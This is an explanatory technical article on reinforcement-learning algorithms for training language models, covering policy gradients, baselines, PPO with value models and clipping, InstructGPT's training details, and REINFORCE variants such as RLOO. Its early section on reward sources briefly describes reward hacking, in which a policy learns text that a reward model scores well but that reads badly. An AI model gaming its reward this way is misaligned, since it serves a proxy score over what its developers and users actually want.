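# Reinforcement-learning algorithms for frontier language models, 2022–2025: from PPO to GRPO, GSPO and VAPO

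## How does reinforcement learning change a language model?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has been trained on example answers. Between 2022 and 2025, the published algorithms for this stage moved from proximal policy optimization (PPO) back to the much older REINFORCE, then to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and in 2025 to GSPO and VAPO. All of these algorithms share the same basic procedure.

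A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is then a product over its tokens, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

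where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. In reinforcement learning a policy is any such assignment of probabilities to actions, so the language model in training is the policy. Whatever reinforcement learning does to the model, it does by moving probability from some answers to others.

In reinforcement learning, the policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward. The optimizer then adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable, and the slightly altered policy produces the next batch. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce example answers that somebody else wrote. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that fine-tuning pulls the model token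 by token towards a given text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on complete responses and supplies negative as well as positive examples.

### Where the reward comes from

For questions of taste, tone or helpfulness there is no answer key, so developers train a second model to stand in for human judgement. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model $r$ then learns to give scores that make those recorded choices as likely as possible, under the assumption that

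$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. With a gap of 1, it predicts that about 73 percent will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and with a gap of 2, about 88 percent. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale.

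For mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as whether the final number matches the known solution or whether the code passes its tests. This reward is usually just 1 or 0. The same algorithms work with either kind of reward. A reward model is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy that trains against it for long enough can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly. An automatic check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, since a check on the final number does not assess the rest of the answer.

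### The policy gradient

The quantity to maximize is the average reward of the policy's answers. For a single prompt,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. Llama 3, to take the example in Zeng and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which already allows some 16 billion answers of two tokens each. An estimate from a handful of samples has to do instead, and a small identity makes one possible. Because the derivative of $\log \pi$ is the derivative of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, we have $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and therefore

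$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last expression, called the policy gradient, is an average over answers that the policy produces. To estimate it, one samples a few answers, finds the direction in weight space that would make each answer more probable, multiplies that direction by the answer's reward, and takes the mean. Because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, the direction for an answer is the sum of the directions for its tokens. The derivation uses the reward only as a number and never needs its derivative, so a pass-or-fail test works as well as a smooth score.

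Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this class of methods REINFORCE and showed that their weight adjustments, averaged over all possible samples, lie along the gradient of expected reward. The adjustment from a single batch can point in quite a different direction, and much of the later work on algorithms is an attempt to reduce this noise.

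### The baseline

Suppose the policy samples four answers to an arithmetic word problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose also that its long-run success rate on this prompt is 0.25. Plain REINFORCE multiplies each answer's direction by its reward. The alternative is to first subtract a baseline, a fixed number representing the expected reward on this prompt, from every reward.

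| Answer | Reward | Weight without baseline | Weight with baseline 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Without the baseline, the update raises the probability of the correct answer and makes no use of the other three. With the baseline, it raises that probability slightly less and lowers the probability of each wrong answer. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. The advantage is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse.

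It may look as though subtracting a number from the rewards would change what the policy learns. On average it does not, as Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of the course that accompanies the textbook, proves in three steps. The term that the baseline $b$ adds to the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

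Probabilities sum to 1, so any change in the model's parameters that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely by the same total. A multiplier common to all answers therefore cancels out. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of which answer the policy sampled. It may depend on the prompt, and it should, because a reward of 0.5 is good on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one.

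The baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate, and a toy version of the example shows by how much. Let a single weight control only the probability $p$ of a correct answer, with $p = \sigma(\theta) = 0.25$. Then $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is $1 - p = 0.75$ for a correct answer and $-p = -0.25$ for a wrong one, and the true gradient is $p(1-p) = 0.1875$. Without a baseline, a sampled answer contributes 0.75 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. With the baseline, a correct answer contributes $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$ and a wrong one $(-0.25) \times (-0.25) = 0.0625$. Both versions average 0.1875, but the variance per answer falls from about 0.105 to about 0.047. The improvement is visible in batches where all four answers are wrong, which happens about 32 percent of the time. Plain REINFORCE makes no update on these batches, whereas the version with the baseline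 still moves the weight in the right direction.

The effect is much larger when the zero point of the rewards is arbitrary, as it is with a reward model. Suppose the four rewards are 11, 10, 10 and 10. Plain REINFORCE now pushes all four answers up, the wrong ones nearly as hard as the correct one, and relies on cancellation over many batches to separate them. In the toy version, the variance per answer is about 21.7. A baseline of 10.25 restores the exact advantages in the table and brings the variance back to 0.047. With the original rewards, a baseline of 2 would leave the expected gradient unchanged but raise the variance to about 0.29. The proof holds for any baseline, but only one close to the expected reward can be relied on to reduce the variance.

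### Credit for single tokens

So far, every token in an answer has received the same push. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75, so each of its tokens gets a push of 0.75, including the filler words and any false start corrected later. A value model makes it possible to treat tokens differently. It is a second trained network that takes a partial answer and predicts the final reward. The change in its prediction after each token measures how much that token raised or lowered the expected reward.

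Suppose the value model predicts 0.25 for the bare prompt, and its prediction rises to 0.90 once the correct answer has set up the right equation. The step that set up the equation gets a credit of 0.65, and the rest of the answer, which ends with a reward of 1, gets the remaining 0.10. For one of the wrong answers, the prediction might rise from 0.25 to 0.60, drop to 0.05 at a multiplication error, and finish at 0. The opening then gets +0.35, the error −0.55 and the ending −0.05. The credits add up to 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for the wrong one, just as in the table, but most of the negative credit now goes to the error. If the value model misjudges partial answers, credit goes to the wrong steps. Generalized advantage estimation, the formula PPO uses to compute token advantages, therefore has a setting that controls how much to rely on the value model.

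### Reusing a batch

The policy gradient derived above is an average over answers from the current policy, so each batch of answers is valid for only one gradient step. After that step the policy has changed, and the batch no longer matches it. Taking several steps per batch would reduce the amount of sampling, which is slow, particularly for models that write out long chains of reasoning. But Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, which introduced PPO, that repeated steps on the plain objective often lead to "destructively large policy updates".

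The usual repair is the importance ratio, the probability of an answer or token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the first step raises the success rate on the example prompt from 25 to 30 percent by raising the probability of every correct answer in the same proportion. One in four answers in the old batch is correct. Weighting that answer by $\rho = 0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2$ gives an average reward of $1.2 / 4 = 0.30$, which is the new policy's success rate, without any new samples. Training can likewise use the old batch to maximize the average of $\rho$ times the advantage. At the first step $\rho$ is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. At later steps $\rho$ corrects for how far the policy has drifted from the one that generated the batch.

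The correction is only as good as the overlap between the two policies. An answer that the old policy sampled once by luck and that the new policy strongly favours gets a huge weight, and the estimate then hangs on that one answer. Worse, the optimizer has every opportunity to bring this about, since raising $\rho$ on an answer with a positive advantage always raises the objective. PPO therefore clips the ratio. For each token it maximizes

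$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Take a token of the correct answer that had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it. The updates may raise it to 0.12, at which point $\rho$ reaches 1.2, the objective goes flat and the token's gradient disappears. For a token of a wrong answer the gradient disappears once its probability has fallen from 0.10 to 0.08. The minimum in the formula keeps the brake one-sided. If updates for other prompts have accidentally lowered the correct token to 0.07, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two and the gradient still pulls the token back up. Clipping does not forbid the ratio from leaving the range, then; it takes away the reward for pushing it out.

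Schulman and colleagues tested ways to limit policy updates on seven simulated robotics tasks, using three random seeds per task and networks with two layers of 64 units. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without any limit, the average score was −0.39, which was negative because of one task, a simulated running animal. Clipping scored between 0.70 and 0.82, with the best result at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and penalties on the distance from the sampling policy scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The experiment is good evidence that some limit is necessary when reusing a batch, but weaker evidence that clipping is the best one. It provides little evidence about models millions of times larger that start from a competent policy.

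### Two limits, two anchors

Clipping restrains how much the policy changes in each batch, but it does not limit the total change over training. It compares the current policy with the policy that sampled the batch, and after each batch the updated model becomes the new sampling policy. The permitted range then starts again around that model. Even if clipping held the token in the example to a factor of 1.2 in every batch, ten batches could raise its probability from 0.10 to about 0.62.

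The KL penalty sets a price on the journey. Its anchor is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and its name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they agree. With a weight $\beta$, the training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

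In practice, the developer either subtracts $\beta$ times the logarithm from each sampled answer's reward or adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to give the correct answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the reward falls from 1 to 0.77. The penalty depends on the policy's total distance from its starting point, regardless of how many small steps it took to get there. The penalties in the 2017 robotics experiment had the same name but measured distance from the sampling policy, so they served the same purpose as clipping.

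Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that clipping keeps the optimization stable, while the KL penalty stops the policy from drifting to degenerate text that a reward model happens to score highly. It follows that the penalty matters less when the reward is verifiable, and many developers of reasoning models reduce it or drop it. Clipping has no effect when a developer takes only one gradient step per batch, because the ratio is still 1 at that step. Lambert describes taking a single step as common for language models, though not universal. The open Tülu 3 models were trained with four update passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters and one at 405 billion, and DAPO, an algorithm from ByteDance, takes 16 steps per batch. If a run uses one step per batch and no KL penalty, only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the model moves, regardless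 of the algorithm.

### What the algorithms do differently

Lambert says that in most training on human feedback, the outcome depends mainly on the quality of the data and the reward, while the algorithm mostly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he gives no experimental evidence for it in the lecture. But it fits the mathematics, since the algorithms all use the same policy gradient and differ in how they estimate it and limit the steps.

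The example used the policy's true success rate on the prompt, 0.25, as the baseline, but in practice this rate is unknown. PPO trains a value model to predict it, which requires keeping another large network in memory. REINFORCE can use an average of recent rewards instead, while its leave-one-out variant and GRPO compare an answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

An algorithm with a value model can give each token its own advantage, as with the multiplication error. Algorithms without one usually give every token in an answer the same advantage, here +0.75 or −0.25. This is cruder, but it doesn't depend on possibly inaccurate predictions about half-finished answers.

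Samples become stale when a model takes repeated steps on one batch, or when some machines keep sampling with old weights while others train. Lambert adds that the software for generating answers and the software for training can give slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. REINFORCE in its basic form has no importance ratio and needs fresh samples for every step. PPO and GRPO compute a ratio for each token, while GSPO computes one for the whole answer and adjusts it for length. The adjustment is necessary because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a thousand tokens each become 1 percent more likely, the raw ratio is about 21,000.

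## Why did InstructGPT use PPO, and what did PPO cost?

OpenAI made the InstructGPT models by training GPT-3 on human demonstrations and preferences so that it would follow instructions. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Given a French prompt for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story assignments. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They used PPO for the reinforcement-learning stage because two earlier OpenAI projects had, and they did not compare it with any other reinforcement-learning algorithm.

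### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. OpenAI then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this was an efficient way to collect them. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, and OpenAI trained it on the comparisons with the sigmoid formula given earlier. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so OpenAI shifted the scores to make the contractors' own demonstrations average 0. In a cross-validation test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made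 by contractors whose data they had trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so there was little room for a better score.

### A reward for every token

The PPO stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no further human labels. The policy started from a fine-tuned GPT-3, and a frozen fine-tuned model served as the reference. For each prompt, the policy generated an answer of up to 1,000 tokens, and the reward model scored the complete answer.

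PPO works token by token, however, so each token needs a reward of its own. Every token $y_t$ receives a KL penalty, and the last token, at position $T$, also receives the reward model's score:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole answer. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. With that setting, a 100-token answer loses one point of reward if each token is about 1.65 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. When two answers differ by one point, the reward model predicts that 73 percent of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one. The policy could therefore move far from the reference model if doing so raised the reward model's score enough.

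*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the penalty limits drift and also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. When the penalty is part of the reward, a token's advantage can include the penalties on later tokens, so the policy can learn to avoid openings that lead to strange text.

### Generalized advantage estimation

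PPO turns these rewards into advantages with generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated walking robots. Let $V(x, y_{<t})$ be the value model's prediction of the reward still to come after the tokens written so far. The method first computes how far each token changed the outlook, and then adds up these changes from the current token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

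$$\delta_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

$V$ counts as zero after the last token. The general formula also has a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, but OpenAI applied no discount.

The earlier arithmetic example included a wrong answer for which the value model's prediction rose from 0.25 to 0.60 with the opening, fell to 0.05 at a multiplication error, and ended with a reward of 0. If each of these steps is treated as a single token and the KL penalty is left out, the advantages are:

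| Step | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | +0.35 | +0.06 | −0.25 |
| Multiplication error | −0.55 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| Ending | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the opening gets credit for raising the value model's prediction of the final reward. With $\lambda = 1$, its advantage is the final reward minus the prediction for the bare prompt, so training suppresses a good opening because of a later mistake. However, the value model's errors cannot change the expected gradient when $\lambda = 1$, because the model then serves only as a baseline that depends on the tokens already written. The gradient is noisier, though, because each token's advantage includes the randomness of everything that followed. Setting $\lambda = 0$ reduces this noise but lets the value model's errors bias the gradient. Schulman and his co-authors consider such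 bias the worse problem, since it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. Values between 0 and 1 are a compromise between noise and bias.

### The two updates

PPO then updates two networks. The policy maximizes the clipped objective given earlier, with $\hat{A}_t$ as the advantage of each token, and the value model minimizes its squared prediction error:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(x, y_{<t}) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2\Big]$$

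$\phi$ denotes the value model's weights and $\hat{G}_t$ its training target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a study of preference training, uses the sum of the rewards the answer received from token $t$ onwards as the target.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI sampled 512 answers per batch, split them into eight minibatches of 64, and took one gradient step on each. The full run of 256,000 answers took 500 batches and 4,000 steps. The clipping range was $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but the importance ratio is 1 on the first minibatch of each batch, so clipping could only affect the other seven.

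### Why the value model started as a reward model

In PPO, the policy and the value model can share one network with two outputs. Stiennon and colleagues kept them separate, because early updates to the value output could otherwise damage the language model they were training. They initialized the value model with the reward model's weights, and InstructGPT did the same. The reward and value models both take a prompt with an answer and return a number about the answer's quality, so a copy of the reward model already represents much of what the value model needs.

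Copying the reward model gives the value model only a partial head start, because the reward model was trained on complete answers, while the value model must also score partial ones. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) prints the outputs of a one-billion-parameter reward model after each token of a summary. The final score is 0.65, but the outputs for the first tokens lie between about −4 and −7 and rise only near the end. A value model copied from this network would start by badly underrating every unfinished answer, and PPO would have to correct that error during training.

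InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a value model of the same size, for all three policies. OpenAI also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which could reach a lower loss. But its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for the value model, and using it would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the smaller model led to equally strong policies.

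### PPO-ptx

The first PPO models followed instructions better but did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a second term to the policy's objective, which rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

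At every step OpenAI computed one gradient from PPO and another from this text, multiplied the second by $\gamma = 27.8$, and added the two. The run used eight times as many pretraining examples as sampled answers. "InstructGPT" normally means the models trained in this way. For the 175-billion-parameter models, the scores without worked examples in the prompt were:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO-ptx |
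|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), accuracy | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage), F1 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation), F1 | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage), F1 | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The pretraining term recovered most of the lost performance on SQuAD and QuAC, but very little on DROP. On DROP, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning had already lost nearly as much as the PPO model, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the PPO policies started from different models than the supervised one in the table. The supervised model in the table trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, while the models used to start PPO trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

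Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore the scores on SQuAD and DROP, even when the team raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. It also sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, which were mostly requests for writing, brainstorming and chat. It does little directly to preserve abilities that those answers don't use.

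### What the contractors preferred

The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization.

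These comparisons measure the whole procedure, including the demonstrations. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning is a better measure of what the reward model and PPO added. InstructGPT won that comparison 73.4 percent of the time. This is strong evidence for training on preferences, but it does not show that PPO was better than a simpler policy-gradient method, because every reinforcement-learning run in the comparison used PPO.

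### Why PPO was the default

OpenAI had developed PPO in 2017 as a simpler replacement for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which solves a constrained optimization problem at every update. Schulman and colleagues wrote that PPO could be implemented by changing a few lines of an ordinary policy-gradient program. They tested it against two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, but by the end of training ACER, one of the other two, led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO was therefore fast, convenient and useful for many kinds of problems, though not always the best method.

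Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. With 5,000 human comparisons, they trained the model to continue text in a chosen style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Their reward already included the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues then scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written reference summaries in 61 percent of comparisons, against 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. Ouyang and colleagues say they followed these two projects, and several people worked on more than one of them. John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

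Lambert recalls that many early projects built on PPO because ChatGPT was widely known to use a variant of it. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward models, calls PPO the standard algorithm for training on human feedback and cites Anthropic's 2022 work by Bai and colleagues alongside OpenAI's. *RLCD* (2023), which replaces human comparisons with automatically generated ones, also uses PPO and refers readers to Bai and colleagues for a full description.

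### Memory and time

PPO with a learned reward needs four models: the policy and value models, which are trained, and the reward and reference models, which are frozen. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a trained model needs 18 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold its weights, gradients and optimizer data, and a frozen one needs 2. If each model has 7 billion parameters, the four need about 280 gigabytes, including 126 for the value model. Supervised fine-tuning of one such model needs 126 gigabytes.

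The value model's share of memory depends on its size relative to the policy. By the same estimate, the largest InstructGPT run needed about 3,600 gigabytes, of which its comparatively small value model took only 3 percent. The run would have needed 7,000 gigabytes if the reward and value models had been as large as the policy. For the smallest policy, the value model was more than four times as large as the policy and took about three quarters of the memory.

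Groups with less hardware could not always use PPO to train all of a model's weights. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), a paper on reducing PPO's memory use, omits experiments that do so because of their "extreme cost" and trains only small added matrices. Updating the value model also takes time. In measurements from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a training step took 582 seconds, including 160 for updating the policy and 151 for updating the value model. A variant with a frozen value model took 421 seconds per step and reduced peak memory from 32.4 to 23.0 gigabytes per GPU.

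Generating the answers took another 181 seconds in the same test, and any algorithm that learns from fresh samples requires this step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on recorded comparisons, without online sampling or a separate reward model.

The largest InstructGPT PPO run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 12 times as much as supervised fine-tuning but less than 2 percent of what GPT-3's pretraining had used. PPO's computation mattered more to researchers who started from a model someone else had pretrained.

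### Small details and tuning

Huang and colleagues set out to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results with open models and listed more than 20 implementation details. One concerns dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability on each pass, so the importance ratio is not 1 even before the first update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The 2017 paper had named compatibility with dropout as an advantage of PPO over TRPO, but Huang and colleagues had to turn dropout off for language models.

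Another detail is the handling of the special token that marks the end of an answer. Many programs also use this token to pad short answers to a common length, then exclude every copy of it from training. The model therefore never learns to stop, and its summaries often run on. PPO's equations don't cover this problem. Once the details were right, the method was fairly dependable. The team used one learning rate for every stage and model size, and its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

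The KL penalty also needs tuning. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the distance near a target. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that most later implementations went back to a fixed value. Its own experiments used 0.05, but 0.0325 worked better with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so changing the reward model can mean retuning the penalty.

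### Many predictions from one score

The value model has to predict an answer's final reward after every token, but the reward model gives only one score, at the end. In a 500-token answer, all 500 predictions therefore have the same training target, apart from the small KL penalties on the remaining tokens. That target doesn't show which tokens made the answer good or bad. The value model can learn this only from many answers that begin similarly but receive different scores.

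InstructGPT's training offered few direct comparisons of this kind, because the policy answered each prompt only about eight times in the entire run (256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts). The value model had to generalize across prompts while the policy whose rewards it was predicting kept changing. Lambert writes that research has not established best practices for training a value function from a language model. Longer answers make the task harder, as ByteDance later found with long chains of reasoning.

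## Why did researchers return to REINFORCE?

PPO's value model takes memory and training time, and it has to learn hundreds of predictions from a single score. *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) and *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models can be trained without one. Both returned to REINFORCE, the 1992 method that multiplies each answer's gradient by its reward, and computed the baseline from extra answers instead of using a value model.

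### Starting from a trained model

In the robotics and video-game tests of the 2017 PPO paper, the policy started from random weights, so it acted almost at random at first. With such a policy, a few lucky episodes can produce a very large gradient, and one bad update can spoil the next batch of data. Clipping and a value model both protect against this.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this danger is much smaller for a language model, because pretraining and fine-tuning have already made it competent. They measured the next-token probabilities of a fine-tuned Llama-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. After the first token of an answer, the most likely next token held about 60 percent of the probability, and the top 16 held more than 90 percent. The policy is effectively choosing among a handful of options at each step, so its gradients should be less noisy than the size of the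 vocabulary suggests. Earlier researchers who found REINFORCE too noisy for language had started from random or weak models.

To test the idea, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B with PPO on dialogue data and changed one part at a time. They first varied λ, the setting in generalized advantage estimation that trades noise against bias. The reward rose as they increased λ from 0 to 0.5, 0.95 and 1, so the setting with the most noise and no added bias did best. They conclude that the noise was too small to justify adding bias to reduce it. But an inaccurate value model could produce the same pattern, because a lower λ passes more of the value model's errors on to the policy.

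Next they switched off clipping, which made no meaningful difference. Also removing the importance ratio, with λ at 1, if anything improved the reward slightly. Clipping had affected less than 5 percent of the loss on average. But the team took only two gradient steps per batch, and the ratio is always 1 at the first step, so clipping could take effect only at the second. The result may not hold for InstructGPT's eight steps per batch or DAPO's sixteen.

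### The whole answer as one action

PPO treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state. This suits robotics, where the same action can have different results and rewards may arrive along the way. In language-model training, however, adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, and the reward model scores only the finished answer. Li and colleagues add that a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters usually finishes an answer within three seconds. A trainer can therefore wait for the real score instead of predicting it before the answer is finished.

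Ahmadian and colleagues therefore treat the whole answer as one action, which makes the task a bandit problem: the policy sees a prompt, chooses an answer and receives a reward. The model still writes one token at a time, and only the weight given to each token in the update changes. The reward $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the complete answer, and every token has the same weight, $R - b$, where $b$ is the baseline. In the token-level version with λ = 1, a token's weight includes only the KL penalties from that token onwards, and the baseline is the value model's prediction for the text so far. The two versions have the same average gradient, because terms that depend only on the preceding text cancel out on average, as a fixed baseline does. The whole-answer version needs no value model, but it loses the noise reduction that a good one could provide.

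### Baselines without a value model

The replacement that needs the least compute is a moving average of all the rewards so far in training. It is the same for easy and hard prompts, so it fits neither very well.

ReMax generates one additional answer by always picking the most likely token (the argmax), and subtracts this greedy answer's reward from the sampled answer's reward. The gradient remains unbiased because the greedy answer depends on the prompt and the current policy but not on the sampled answer. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the name combines REINFORCE with argmax.

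REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues take from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling, samples $k$ answers to each prompt. The baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R(x, y_j)$$

In the running example, the policy samples four answers to a word problem and only the first is correct. The other three answers all have a reward of 0, so the correct answer's baseline is 0 and its advantage is 1. For each wrong answer, one of the other three is correct, so its baseline is 1/3 and its advantage is −1/3.

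| Baseline | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (0.25) | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Greedy answer, if it is wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Average of the other three answers (RLOO) | +1 | −1/3 |
| Average of all four answers | +0.75 | −0.25 |

RLOO leaves an answer's own reward out of its baseline because the baseline must not depend on that answer. If the average includes all four answers, the correct answer raises its own baseline, and every advantage shrinks to three quarters of its RLOO value. The direction of the update stays the same, so a larger learning rate can make up for the difference.

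In the earlier toy calculation, with a single weight and a success rate of 0.25, the variance of the gradient estimate for a group of four answers is about 0.026 without a baseline, 0.018 with RLOO and 0.012 with the true success rate as the baseline. RLOO thus achieves about 60 percent of the improvement over plain REINFORCE that the true success rate would give, without needing to know that rate. In the 32 percent of groups where all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so RLOO provides no learning signal.

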